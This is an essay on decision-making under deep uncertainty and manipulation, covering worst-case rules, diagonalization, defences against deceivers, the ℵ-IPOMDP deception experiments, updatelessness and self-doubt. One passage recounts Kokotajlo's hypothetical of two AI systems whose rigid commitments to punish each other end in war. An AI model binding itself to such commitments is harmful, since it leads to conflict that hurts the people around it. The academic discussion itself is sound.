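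An agent between these extremes may never settle on one action. While it acts cautiously, its models may explain the results well, so its concern fades and it tries something bolder. The bolder action produces results that the models can't explain, and the agent becomes cautious again. Lanzani uses this pattern to explain cycles in monetary policy, in which a central bank alternates between conservative and aggressive measures.

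This improves on a fixed level of caution, but the agent still needs a view of the situation. Lanzani notes that no single c is guaranteed to work in every problem. His result also requires that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, which excludes cases where the agent learns only about the action it takes. The agent may be wrong about the probabilities, but its list of possible outcomes must be complete.

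### Ngo's objections

The researcher Richard Ngo raised two objections to worst-case rules in a comment on Habryka's *Paranoia* (2025), an essay about coping with people who try to deceive us. One is that there is no good way to make such rules less cautious. Maximin suits an opponent who always does the worst thing possible, but most opponents don't. The Hurwicz criterion is less cautious, but Ngo calls it "very hacky" because it ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes, as in the example of the two cars with ten possible histories.

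That is a fair criticism of the Hurwicz criterion, but it seems too strong when applied to worst-case rules in general. An agent that uses a set of probabilities can become less cautious by narrowing the set. Under the worst-case rule, a buyer who puts the chance of a good car between 0.5 and 0.8 should walk away, but one who puts it between 0.65 and 0.8 should buy, because the expected gain is at least 500. Lanzani's λ also allows any degree of caution and takes every outcome into account. Part of the objection still stands, since a worst-case rule doesn't specify how wide the set should be. Lanzani can use evidence to settle this because his agent faces the same problem many times.

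Ngo also objects that an adversary might do something the agent never thought of. Maximin works in chess programs because both players know every legal move. Habryka replied that a more intelligent adversary with a great many ways to attack is enough to explain the difficulty. Ngo answered that someone guarding a long border at least knows where the border is, while the agents he has in mind don't know what they have to defend.

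This objection clearly applies to maximin, whose advice to the car buyer reversed when we added a column. Infra-Bayesianism partly avoids it, because the homeowner's model stays true whatever the blackmailer writes and whenever the letters come, so the owner doesn't have to imagine the possibilities. But if the blackmailer starts releasing termites into the houses of people who refuse, the model becomes false and its guarantee no longer applies. An agent doesn't have to list what might happen in the part of the world it leaves unspecified, but it still has to judge which part that should be.

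Ngo admits that "Knightian uncertainty" may be a sloppy name for not knowing which concepts to use. He hopes for a theory that covers this kind of uncertainty and treats ordinary probability as the special case where the agent understands its surroundings well enough that it doesn't need to be suspicious.

### Deciding how to decide

If no rule is best in every situation, an agent has to choose between rules, and it seems to need another rule for that. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives an example in which this problem arises even though the agent has all the relevant information. A player can take $100, or take a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The player knows the number, but working out whether it is prime takes effort. The player could guess, use a calculator or buy a book of methods. Choosing between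 these also takes effort, as does deciding how much effort to spend on that choice. Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asks whether this regress is a genuine problem.

Lipman looks for where the regress stops. He starts with the basic actions and adds every procedure for reducing the player's uncertainty about them. He then adds the uncertainty about those procedures and every way of reducing that, and so on. The regress stops at a set of options that already includes every way of investigating the options in it.

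The finite levels 1, 2, 3 and so on are generally not enough, because a procedure that investigates something at every level in turn doesn't belong to any of them. They are enough under strict limits, for example if no procedure can exceed a fixed finite number of steps, and each step has finitely many possible results and can depend on only finitely many things. Without those limits, Lipman continues the sequence beyond the finite levels, using the infinite numbers of set theory. He proves that the sequence always stops at some point, provided there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how much information one calculation can use.

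In Lipman's account, the regress arises when an economist tries to describe the player's options completely. He doesn't suggest that the player thinks through it. Once the description is complete, he assumes that the player takes whichever option seems best, even if that impression is mistaken. An economist can then consistently model a person with limited abilities as choosing the best procedure, but this doesn't help the person find a good one.

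Other results are less encouraging. Lipman notes that Mongin and Walliser (1988) reached different conclusions by a different approach in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*. Mongin (2000) argues in *Does optimization imply rationality?* that the regress counts against the idea that optimising is enough to make an agent rational. Thorstad (2022) reports in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* that Mongin finds a solution only when the agent's procedure gives the same action in every state of the world, so a car buyer using such a procedure would ignore the inspector.

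Jon Elster proposed simply stopping at some level and doing something good enough. Thorstad objects that Elster assumes what he needs to show, namely that it is rational to stop there. An agent also has to decide what counts as good enough. Thorstad instead judges each level separately. Whether to buy a car is one question, and how long to spend thinking about it is another. People face only the first few such questions, because they can't act on the higher ones, and the best answer to a high-level question may be not to deliberate at all. The drawback of this view is that someone can be rational in using a quick rule and irrational in doing what it recommends. That seems acceptable, since a sensible rule of thumb will sometimes recommend a bad choice.

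A similar regress arises for someone who is unsure which theory of rational choice is correct. *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty* (Trammell, 2021) looks for cases where this regress converges. Suppose a buyer has a credence of 0.7 that a car is good, so that buying it is worth 1,000 by expected utility and −6,000 by maximin. The buyer is torn between the two theories and considers either averaging their values, which gives −2,500, or taking the lower one, which gives −6,000. Torn between these methods too, the buyer again considers averaging, which now gives −4,250, or taking the lower value, which is still −6,000. The gap halves at every level, so the values converge to −6,000. That is maximin's value, even though the buyer never gave maximin more than half the weight, so convergence does not show that the answer is reasonable.

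Tarsney argues in *Metanormative Regress* that we can avoid the regress only if at least one norm applies to everyone, whatever they believe about norms. On this view, a rule could bind a person who has not chosen it.

People also follow rules they never chose. A buyer whose parents always had a car inspected before buying it may do the same out of habit. This shows that the regress can't prevent anyone from acting, because deliberation has to begin with some procedure it didn't select. That procedure may still not be a good one. The habit may have served the parents well because most cars in their town had been in floods, and the buyer may live somewhere else.

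### Fixed rules and virtues

Ngo suggests that the best kind of ethics depends on how many people are trying to mislead us. Judging acts by their consequences works well when few are, virtues such as honesty or loyalty work better as the number grows, and fixed duties work best when it is highest. He reasons that an adversary has fewer ways to exploit the decisions of an agent who follows a duty.

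The homeowner's case supports him. An owner who never pays blackmailers does as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, without any hypotheses about termites. This owner doesn't have to predict what each response will lead to, but still has to recognise blackmail. Suppose a neighbour finds termites under the shared fence and writes to ask for 1,000 towards treating both houses. If the treatment would prevent damage of 10,000, an owner who takes the letter for blackmail and refuses to pay makes an expensive mistake.

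Another commenter proposed extending Ngo's idea from adversaries to uncertainty in general, because duties rely on fewer assumptions that might be wrong. The car table suggests that this goes too far. "Never buy a used car" protects a buyer from dishonest dealers by making everything they say irrelevant. When the surprise is an employer's move, nobody is trying to mislead the buyer, who gains nothing by ignoring the news and loses a job. The virtue of carefulness works better here, because a careful buyer who hears a rumour about the move will look into it even if no rule mentions employers. But a dishonest dealer can exploit that responsiveness, for instance by starting the rumour.

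The case for a fixed rule is stronger when the agent expects opponents than when it expects only surprises, and the agent needs some view of its surroundings to know which to expect. Since that view can change, the agent has a reason not to adopt a rule permanently. When Kosoy suggested letting agents bind themselves in advance, Demski worried that they would make stupid commitments before they had learned enough to make good ones. Kosoy replied that the commitments would have to expire. For example, a homeowner could refuse every letter for a year and then check whether the houses of people who refuse have had more termites than before.

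## Acting when an adversary can shape what one believes

A homeowner who reviews a commitment after a year has to look at a record of termite damage, which the blackmailer may have altered. Information can mislead an agent because it contains an error, because someone is deceiving the agent about something it already knows to ask about, or because someone is also manipulating the agent's idea of how people might deceive it.

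### Error, deception and manipulation

An honest inspector who is wrong about one car in ten makes errors that don't depend on what the buyer does with the report, so the buyer can calculate how to allow for them.

Deception is harder to deal with because the deceiver gains from the buyer's mistakes. The standard example comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). Suppose a good car is worth 12,000 to buyers and a lemon 2,000, only sellers can tell which is which, and owners of good cars won't accept less than 8,000. If 30% of the cars on offer are lemons, the average car is worth 9,000 to buyers, and good cars sell. If half are lemons, the average is 7,000, so buyers won't pay 8,000 and owners of good cars keep them. Buyers can work out that only lemons are left, and they won't pay more than 2,000. Each sale of a good car would have made the buyer and owner 4,000 better off in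 total, but none takes place. With many grades of car, the best leave the market first, which lowers the average and drives out the next best.

A buyer can still model all this with ordinary probabilities, as one commenter on Habryka's essay pointed out. The buyer knows that sellers are hiding the quality of the car, and can pay for an inspection. Even a corrupt inspector fits into the table. Let b be the buyer's credence that the dealer has bribed the inspector to pass every car. With the original payoffs and even odds, buying after a pass and walking away after a fail earns on average

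$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[4000(0.9+0.1b)-6000(0.1+0.9b)\right]=1500-2500b.$$

So the buyer should follow the report as long as b is below 0.6.

The calculation needs a value for b, and the dealer may be able to influence this value too. Habryka imagines a dealer who owns the inspection business and has just opened another that certifies inspectors. If the buyer relies on the certificate, the dealer can keep b below 0.6. The buyer could add columns for a corrupt certifier, but would then need evidence about certifiers, and the dealer might supply that as well.

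Ngo reserves "paranoia" mainly for cases where the adversary has shaped what the victim knows about the adversary's methods. By this standard, a market for lemons is a marginal case unless the buyers have never considered that sellers might lie. Chess is also marginal unless one player has been spying on the other's preparations.

This kind of manipulation is the hardest to model because a model needs a list of possibilities and a view of how likely each piece of evidence is under each of them, and the manipulator can influence both. A victim can add the possibility "someone has led me to leave something off this list", but adding it gives no reason to choose one act over another until the victim has some idea of what is missing.

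Habryka argued in reply to Ngo that an agent can't form an accurate hypothesis about what someone smarter will do. If he is right, and a smarter adversary with many ways to attack is enough to explain the difficulty, then no theory of Knightian uncertainty is needed. For example, a dealer who can set each of thirty details of a sale in one of two ways has more than a billion combinations to choose from. A buyer who knows about all thirty details still can't work out how they would respond to each combination, but a clever enough dealer might.

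This explains how a buyer can lose despite knowing about every channel. It doesn't cover the buyer who has never heard of the thirty-first detail, which was Ngo's concern. More time to think would help the first buyer but might not help the second.

### Diagonalization

Habryka's toy model has a larger agent that can simulate a smaller one as often as it likes. Some of the smaller agent's sources of information are controlled channels, meaning that the larger agent can set their content. If the smaller agent's action is a function f of what the controlled channels c and the other channels u contain, the larger agent looks for a setting c* such that

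$$f(c^*,u)=a^*\quad\text{for every }u,$$

where a* is the action it wants. Habryka adds that a setting that makes the action very likely might be enough.

Suppose a car buyer consults an inspector, a certifier, online reviews and a friend, and buys if at least three of them favour the car. The dealer controls every source except the friend. Those three sources can be set in eight ways and the friend can hold either of two opinions, so the dealer can run sixteen simulations and find that three favourable reports will sell the car whatever the friend says. If the buyer starts to distrust perfect reports, the dealer can repeat the search and perhaps have the inspector mention a scratch.

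Habryka calls this diagonalization, after Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which constructs a number that differs from every number on a list. In a follow-up, *Diagonalization* (2025), he shows that two players can't diagonalize each other in rock, paper, scissors. If Ann correctly predicts that Bob will play rock, she plays paper. But if Bob has correctly predicted that, he plays scissors, so Ann's prediction was wrong.

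A commenter objected that the term properly describes someone who defeats a prediction by acting against it, who needn't be the larger agent. Agents can also reason about each other without one containing the other, just as a program in one language can print a program in another that prints the first. The smaller agent may therefore be able to work out something about the larger one. Habryka largely agreed, and said he hadn't meant to rank all agents by size.

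If an adversary can predict an agent's every move, the agent can do little except prepare for the worst case. But a real adversary has to gather information about the victim, use it to predict the victim's behaviour, and search for inputs that produce the desired action. Habryka matches a response to each task. The victim can reveal less, become harder to predict, or ignore the channels the adversary controls.

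### Ignoring controlled channels

If the buyer listens only to the friend, none of the dealer's settings guarantees a sale. Courts do something similar when they keep certain evidence from juries, as does a general who stops reading reports from spies who may be compromised.

To ignore the channels an adversary controls, the agent has to believe that certain channels are controlled and others aren't. Ignoring an honest source is expensive. If the chance of a bribe is only 0.2, a buyer who ignores the inspector gives up 1,000 on average.

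A restriction on sources can also protect a false figure. During the Vietnam War, the CIA analyst Samuel Adams estimated that the enemy had about 600,000 fighters. By his account, a superior refused to use even a lower figure of 500,000 because it "wasn't official", and a conference then settled on 299,000. Habryka cites this as an example of governments limiting which numbers people can argue from when many people have reasons to distort them. But in this case the official channel was also under pressure, and the restriction kept out Adams, who disagreed.

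Another commenter pointed out that a manipulator can benefit from causing distrust. Cults teach their members to distrust outsiders, which leaves the cult as the only source they trust. In the car market, a rival dealer with a corrupt inspector could spread a rumour that the honest inspector takes bribes. If the rumour raises b above 0.6, the buyer stops following the honest report and may turn to the rival's inspector. Habryka agreed and said that manipulators can exploit the methods people use to steady themselves.

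Deciding to ignore a source is itself an action that an adversary might want, which is a serious problem for that response. It helps if the agent's reasons for trusting a source date from before the adversary had any reason to interfere. One commenter gave the example of a dictator who relies on friends from before he took power, when people had little reason to lie to him, though he still has to believe that those friends haven't changed since.

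A less drastic method is to use a suspect source for only one purpose. The buyer could read the dealer's brochure to learn which parts of the car to check, and ignore its praise. The dealer can still direct the buyer's attention this way, so the buyer also needs a list of parts from another source.

### Revealing less

A buyer who hides their budget and their rule for choosing makes the dealer's simulation of them less accurate. To rely on secrecy, the buyer must believe that the dealer doesn't already know these things and can't infer them from similar customers. Secrecy helps little if the dealer has a record of the buyer's past purchases.

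Habryka's own version is more aggressive because it involves removing the adversary from one's surroundings, which requires a belief about who the adversary is. President Truman, for example, ordered loyalty checks on all federal civil servants in 1947. Suppose an agency of 1,000 people includes 10 spies, and its loyalty test correctly identifies 90% of the spies and 90% of the loyal employees. The test flags 9 spies and 99 loyal employees, so only one in twelve flagged people is a spy. The spy it misses may well be the one who understands the test best. Habryka warns that someone who purges too hard may be left with only "competent schemers".

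Even a correct accusation can be hard to confirm. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for spying in 1953, amid worldwide protests. The government did not publish the decrypted Soviet messages that showed Julius's part in a spy ring until 1995.

A commenter separated privacy, which keeps information from the adversary, from disempowerment, which takes away the adversary's control over things the agent cares about. For example, someone might close a bank account shared with a dishonest partner without hiding anything from them. The distinction seems useful because disempowerment can work even against someone who predicts the agent perfectly, though the agent has to know which of the adversary's powers matter.

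### Becoming harder to predict

Suppose a dealer gains 3,000 by selling a lemon as a good car but loses 9,000 if the buyer catches the lie. If the buyer secretly takes the car to a trusted mechanic with probability q, the dealer's expected gain from lying is 3,000(1 − q) − 9,000q. The dealer does better to be honest once q is above 1/4, so the buyer can deter the lie without checking every car.

For this to work, the buyer must know roughly what the dealer stands to gain and lose, and must believe that the dealer can't foresee when the checks will happen. One commenter noted that when people do whatever feels random, an observer may predict their actions more easily than they can themselves. Habryka conceded this, but thought that people can nearly always find enough genuine randomness, except in a few narrow areas of computer security.

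Even a genuinely random choice from a list of actions doesn't stop an adversary from exploiting what the list leaves out. Another commenter observed that a trader who chooses at random between buying, selling and holding is still predictable, because they won't try to crash the exchange's computers. Similarly, if a buyer tosses a coin to decide whether to check the engine, a dealer with a stolen car can't predict the toss but knows that neither result threatens the sale.

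Unpredictability can also backfire. If the adversary's simulation is complete, the adversary has already prepared for an erratic act and may even want it. The commenter who made this point recommended following a protocol in such cases and keeping to a small set of familiar actions. Fraudsters, for example, often succeed by persuading an employee to break a rule. An agent therefore has to judge how good the adversary's model is before choosing between erratic and conservative action.

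The same person had questioned whether Habryka's examples belong together. Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war, which is a threat and has little to do with false information. Spies in a government don't create a market for lemons, and the other two responses often make no sense in an example chosen to illustrate one. Habryka replied that people who face manipulation usually combine all three, and that he had chosen Nixon's case to show one of them on its own.

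The criticism of the Nixon example seems right, since making threats differs from being hard to predict, and Habryka later welcomed a proposal to separate senses of unpredictability. He also admits that his model leaves out auditors and other allies, on whom many of the best defences depend. A warranty, for instance, makes the dealer pay for repairs, so the buyer needs to know less about the car but does need to believe that the dealer will still be in business when the car breaks down.

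### Noticing a deception without being able to explain it

An agent can sometimes tell that its beliefs about someone are wrong without knowing which beliefs would be right. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) built simulated players that do this. The players differ in how many levels of other players' reasoning they can model. A simple player only reacts. A player one level up models others as simple, and a player above that models others as modelling simple players. No player can correctly model an opponent at its own level or higher.

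The main experiment is a game of 12 rounds. In each round a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver thinks the sender is either someone who makes offers at random or one of two simple senders who try to keep as much as possible. Refusing a low offer from a simple sender leads to better offers, but refusing a random sender does not. A receiver who believes the sender is random therefore accepts any offer.

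A more sophisticated sender takes advantage of this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a simple sender would hardly ever make, and the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to produce one sequence of offers as any other, so the low offers don't rule out a random sender. On average, the sender keeps between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on the sender's preferences.

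Alon and colleagues give the receiver two checks. To check behaviour, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers for each type of sender it knows, and measures how far a standard file-compression program can shrink each one. Repetitive sequences shrink more, so a real sequence that shrinks by an unusual amount doesn't fit that type. To check rewards, the receiver compares its total earnings with what it would have earned in simulated games against each type. Once a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for good. When no types are left, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and refuses every further offer.

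The sophisticated sender knows about the checks and can predict when they will catch it. It still imitates a random sender, but it now has to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a plausible amount. With one group of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Against the less demanding of the two sophisticated senders, the best settings doubled the receiver's average earnings, which were 0.1 a round when it was deceived. Against the more demanding one, most settings left the receiver with less than 0.1 a round because the game soon broke down. The sender also lost a lot in those games.

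The checks also cause many false alarms. With the loosest settings, the receiver rejected a genuinely random sender slightly less than half the time, and its average fell from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round. With the strictest settings, it almost always rejected such a sender. No group of settings was best against every sender, so choosing one requires a view of how common deceivers are.

The other experiment uses games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance selects one of two games, and the row player may know which. The column player has to guess from the row player's moves, because neither player sees the payoffs until the end. The row player's gains are as follows.

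| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In game 1, a simple row player, who knows which game is being played, favours the top row. The column player recognises this and chooses the middle, where they lose nothing. But a deceptive row player opens with the bottom row to suggest that they are playing game 2. The column player then chooses the left, which would be safe in game 2 but loses them 4 points in game 1. This deception produced an average gap of 7 points between the two players' rewards.

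A still more sophisticated column player recognises the trick and chooses the right column, so the deceiver loses 2 in each round it plays the bottom row. Alon and colleagues gave this deceiver the behaviour check. It detected that its opponent wasn't behaving like the column player it expected, and switched to the row with the better worst case, which is the top row in game 1. The column player's best reply was the middle column, which gave both players 0.

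These results partly support Habryka's view, since a player can defend itself against a smarter opponent without any theory of what the opponent is doing. But the player still needs accurate models of everyone else. Alon and colleagues assume that a mismatch comes only from the opponent's greater sophistication, but acknowledge that in practice it could come from a mistaken model or an innocent slip. An honest sender of an unfamiliar type could also set off the alarm.

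The ultimatum experiment also shows that being predictable can help the receiver. The receiver's threat to refuse everything restrains the sender only because the sender can foresee it. But once the alarm has gone off, refusing an offer of 0.1 leaves the receiver 0.1 worse off in that round. A receiver who reconsidered then might accept, and a sender who foresaw this would have no reason to fear the threat.

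### Fixing a policy before learning anything exploitable

One solution is to choose a whole policy at the start and not reconsider it. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best given its prior, the beliefs it held before learning anything about the case, even when another action looks better later. It pays in the counterfactual mugging because, before the coin toss, it expected to gain from being willing to pay.

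The game of Chicken shows how this can prevent exploitation. Alice and another driver drive towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. Her payoffs are as follows, and his are the same with the roles reversed.

| | He swerves | He dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 5 | 0 |
| Alice dares | 10 | −20 |

Suppose he moves first and can predict her policy perfectly. If she would swerve after seeing him dare, he dares and she gets 0. If she would dare whatever she saw, he swerves and she gets 10. She does better when her action doesn't depend on what she learns about his.

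The best policy still depends on her prior. Suppose there is a probability c that he is reckless and will dare whatever she does. Always daring is then worth 10(1 − c) − 20c, or 10 − 30c, while a policy of swerving when he dares is worth 0. She should commit to daring only if c is below 1/3.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) considers a case where Alice plans to dare without having thought of reckless drivers. She sees the other driver dare, and only then realizes that he may be reckless. The article proposes that she work out what her prior should have been if she had thought of this at the start, and follow the policy that is best under that prior. If she decides that c should have been 0.5, daring is worth −5, so she swerves. But a normal driver who can foresee this will dare on purpose, to make her think he may be reckless. Alice then swerves and gets 0, when he would otherwise have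 swerved.

He has manipulated her without lying, by adding a true possibility to her list. If she ignores the new idea, he can't exploit her this way, but she loses 20 whenever the other driver really is reckless. The article shows that no policy can always be both best under the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. It recommends following the revised prior anyway, which seems reasonable unless most of the drivers she meets are trying to manipulate her.

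Commitment creates another danger when both sides can commit. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will hurry to commit first, because others will then have to adapt to them. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. An agent commits "first" in this sense if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, even if the other committed earlier. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so such agents are tempted to do it before they have thought enough. If Alice and the other driver each put the chance that the other won't yield at 0.2, each expects to gain 4 on average from committing to dare, so both commit and they crash.

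Kokotajlo also imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand. Each later sees the other as a bully, and they end up at war. He recalls that he once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent can avoid being influenced by the other side if it doesn't simulate that side until after making its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

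In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argues that an agent can't have both the full benefit of learning and the full benefit of commitment. The decision theory researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent can still learn, and responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and restated the problem as deciding which future actions should depend on which information. In a game of Chicken, for example, if Alice's action depends on what the other driver does, she can avoid a crash with a reckless driver, but a normal one can exploit her. Soto holds that no rule can settle how much dependence is best regardless of an agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors will choose different policies and may clash.

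Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't help. Soto points out that unless the agent fixed this decision in advance, it would depend on what the agent had learned, which again gives others a way to influence it. One commenter suggested a compromise in which agents let their own calculations, but not their observations, change their policies. Soto doubted that agents can always tell the two apart, and saw no guarantee that other agents would adopt the same compromise.

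Earlier manipulation can also shape a prior. Before visiting any dealer, a car buyer could resolve to buy only cars that a particular mechanic has passed. Nothing a dealer says afterward will change the buyer's mind. But if a dealer paid someone a year ago to recommend that mechanic, the policy benefits the dealer. A buyer who keeps to the policy will go on using the mechanic even after the bribe comes to light, unless the original plan covered news of a bribe.

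## The regress of checking whether one's own beliefs are corrupted

A buyer who hears that dealers pay strangers to recommend mechanics could look into who recommended their own. But looking into it produces another belief, and a patient dealer could have planted that one too. Set out as an argument, the worry is this:

1. To act reasonably on a belief, a person must judge that nobody planted it.
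2. That judgement is also a belief.
3. Somebody may have planted it too, so the person needs a further judgement before relying on it.
4. The same goes for every further judgement, so nobody can act reasonably on any belief.

Unlike the regress of deciding how to decide, this one would remain even if thinking took no time or effort, because the problem is the source of a person's premises.

### A number for every check

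As found earlier, at even odds a pass justifies buying only if the chance that the dealer has bribed the inspector to pass every car is below 0.6. Suppose the buyer puts it at 0.7. That is too high, so the buyer turns to a rating agency, which vouches for the inspector. An honest agency tells the truth, but one that the dealer has captured vouches for everybody. If k is the chance of capture, the chance of a bribe is now

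$$\frac{0.7k}{0.7k+0.3},$$

which is below 0.6 only if k is below about 0.64. If the buyer puts k at 0.8, the agency's word isn't enough. A newspaper has investigated the agency and reports that it is honest, but the dealer may own the newspaper, in which case it would print that report whatever the truth was. The buyer needs the chance of this to be below 0.45.

| Source | Buyer's credence that it is corrupt | Must be below |
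|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Agency | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Newspaper | not yet known | 0.45 |

In general, if the buyer's credence that a source is corrupt is x and needs to be below t, the credence that the next source is corrupt needs to be below

$$\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-x}{x}.$$

These figures assume that the corruption of one source is independent of the corruption of another. That is optimistic, since a dealer who bribes an inspector has a reason to capture the agency that rates inspectors. An honest inspector gets a good rating whether or not the agency is captured, so k should be the chance of capture *given* that the dealer has bribed the inspector. If every dealer who bribes an inspector also captures the agency, all inspectors get good ratings, and a good rating is no evidence of honesty.

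### One prior for every level

A Bayesian can reply that one prior can cover every combination of cars, inspectors, agencies and newspapers, including any links between them, so the buyer can update on all the reports together instead of judging each level separately. Suppose the chance that the dealer owns the newspaper is 0.3. The newspaper's report then lowers the chance of capture from 0.8 to about 0.55, and the agency's word lowers the chance of a bribe from 0.7 to 0.56. If the car passes inspection, the buyer's credence that it is good is about 0.61. Buying then has an expected gain of about 130, so the buyer should buy.

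By that point the buyer thinks the inspector probably took a bribe. Bribed inspectors pass twice as many cars as honest ones, so the pass raises the chance of a bribe to about 0.72. The buyer is still right to buy, given these credences. The argument's opening premise is therefore too strong. A person can reasonably act on a report without judging it honest, as long as they allow for the chance that it isn't.

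The rejoinder is that someone may have influenced the figure of 0.3 too. Perhaps the dealer has praised the newspaper's independence for months, and the buyer would otherwise have put the chance at 0.6. With that figure, the chance of a bribe before the inspection would have been 0.62, and the buyer should have walked away. The buyer could add "somebody has shaped my prior" to the list of possibilities, but would have to take its probability from the same prior.

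The Bayesian can answer that every prior has a history and that a person can reason well from a bad prior. Levy makes a similar point in *The Epistemic Environment* about detective stories in which the real criminal plants evidence against someone else. A detective who then arrests the wrong person may be mistaken but rational. If so, people can act reasonably on planted beliefs. That seems right about whether to blame the detective. But a buyer who wonders whether to trust a prior wants to keep their money, and knowing that a deceived person can be rational doesn't help with that.

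### Trusting oneself by default

One can also reject the opening premise by saying that people may trust their own minds until they have a reason not to. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that using reasoning to prove our reasoning sound was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest to settle the question. He also thought it arbitrary to trust reason but not the senses, since we got both from the same source. He concluded that we have to start by trusting all our natural faculties.

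The philosopher Crispin Wright has defended a more limited kind of default trust. Roughly, a person is entitled to take something for granted in an inquiry if they have no sufficient reason to doubt it, and if any attempt to justify it would rely on assumptions that are no more secure. On this view, the buyer can take their own arithmetic for granted, because checking it would require more arithmetic. They aren't entitled to trust the inspector by default, because they could have a friend from another town look at the engine.

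This gives the regress a natural place to stop. But a skilled manipulator avoids giving the victim any reason for doubt. The victim is then as entitled as anyone else to trust their own beliefs, so default trust excuses people for relying on planted beliefs without making them less likely to have any. It also provides no standard for when a reason for doubt is sufficient. A buyer who already trusts the dealer will assess any such reason using beliefs that the dealer has influenced.

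### Beliefs that support one another

A person could instead look at how well their beliefs fit together. For example, the inspector, the agency and the newspaper all agree, the car runs smoothly, and the dealer has been right about other things. No single belief has to come first, so the person doesn't have to trace each belief back to an earlier one. Their agreement is real support when the sources are independent, because independent liars would be unlikely to tell the same story.

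But a manipulator can arrange for beliefs to fit together. A car dealer might say that every rival in town sells flood-damaged cars, and invite the buyer to look it up. The buyer does genuine research on the question the dealer chose, finds news reports about one rival who sold such cars, and concludes that the dealer is well informed.

Once the buyer trusts the dealer, correcting individual claims may do little good. Suppose the buyer is 95% sure that the dealer is honest and 80% sure that a consumer group is accurate. The buyer assumes that an accurate group accuses only dishonest dealers, and an inaccurate one accuses everybody. If the group accuses this dealer, a buyer who applies Bayes' rule correctly will lose far more trust in the group than in the dealer. Their confidence in the group's accuracy falls to 17%, while their confidence in the dealer's honesty falls only to 79%.

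Accusations from two more groups would lower the buyer's credence in the dealer to about 0.13, but only if the buyer thinks the groups make mistakes independently of one another. If the dealer has already persuaded the buyer that the groups all work for a rival, the extra accusations have no effect. A critic may do better to attack the buyer's reasons for trusting the dealer, which are usually that the dealer knows about cars, means well and has principles. Emails in which the dealer laughs at customers would do this even if the buyer doesn't trust the critic, as long as the buyer accepts that the emails are genuine.

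### Whether people can coherently doubt their own judgement

A doctor has just diagnosed an embolism when a colleague points out to her that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives this example of higher-order doubt, or doubt about whether one's own beliefs or reasoning are reliable. The doctor has learned nothing new about the patient, but she should probably be less confident and check her work.

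Her doubt is hard to describe without contradiction. If she believes the diagnosis, knows that she believes it, and also believes that her answer about this patient is wrong, whatever it is, she would have to believe both that the patient has an embolism and that the patient doesn't. Milder doubts cause the same difficulty. If she is more than 99% confident of the diagnosis and knows that she is, she can't coherently think there is a 5% chance that the diagnosis is one of her confident mistakes, since that would mean a 5% chance that it is false.

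The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that evidence of her own unreliability leaves a doctor with three bad options. She can accept that she is unreliable and be incoherent, revise her diagnosis without being able to say why, or ignore the evidence. If these were her only options, the regress could hardly begin, because nobody could coherently take seriously the possibility that their own current beliefs were corrupt.

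Roush, in *Second Guessing*, offers a way out. She distinguishes a person's credence in a claim from the objective probability that the claim is true when the person has that credence. If you believe something to degree n, and think that it has probability z when you believe it to that degree, you should change your credence to z. As a formula, with P for the person's credences and PR for objective probability, the rule is

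$$P\big(q \mid P(q)=n \;\text{ and }\; PR(q\mid P(q)=n)=z\big)=z.$$

An eyewitness who is 95% sure who the murderer was should become less confident on learning that such witnesses are right less than 95% of the time. Someone who learns that they tend to be underconfident should become more confident. To keep the rule coherent, Roush denies that a rational person must know their own credences perfectly. She regards what someone believes as an empirical matter, like how many people have swine flu. That seems a small concession, because few people could say whether their credence in something is 0.93 or 0.94.

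### Correcting for one's track record

The rule could start a regress of its own. A person who has moved from n to z can ask how reliable they are after making that kind of correction, then correct again, and so on. Roush answers that each correction needs evidence the person has not already used, and that such evidence soon runs out.

Suppose a buyer has been 90% confident about 50 past cars, of which 35 turned out to be good. The buyer should lower their confidence in the present car to 70%, which is still high enough to buy. But the buyer had also made this correction in ten of those 50 cases, and only five of those ten cars were good. That suggests a further correction to 50%, which is too low to buy. If the buyer has never made this second correction before, they have no record to check it against, and the process ends. Each question in this process is about a narrower set of cases than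 the last, and chronic second-guessers rarely have the evidence to answer it. Roush thinks they go wrong by supposing that they are asking the same question each time.

This is a better reason to stop than exhaustion, but the buyer may stop at the wrong point. Someone who is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting five or fewer cases right out of ten, so the second correction may have been a response to bad luck. A shorter record makes such errors more likely.

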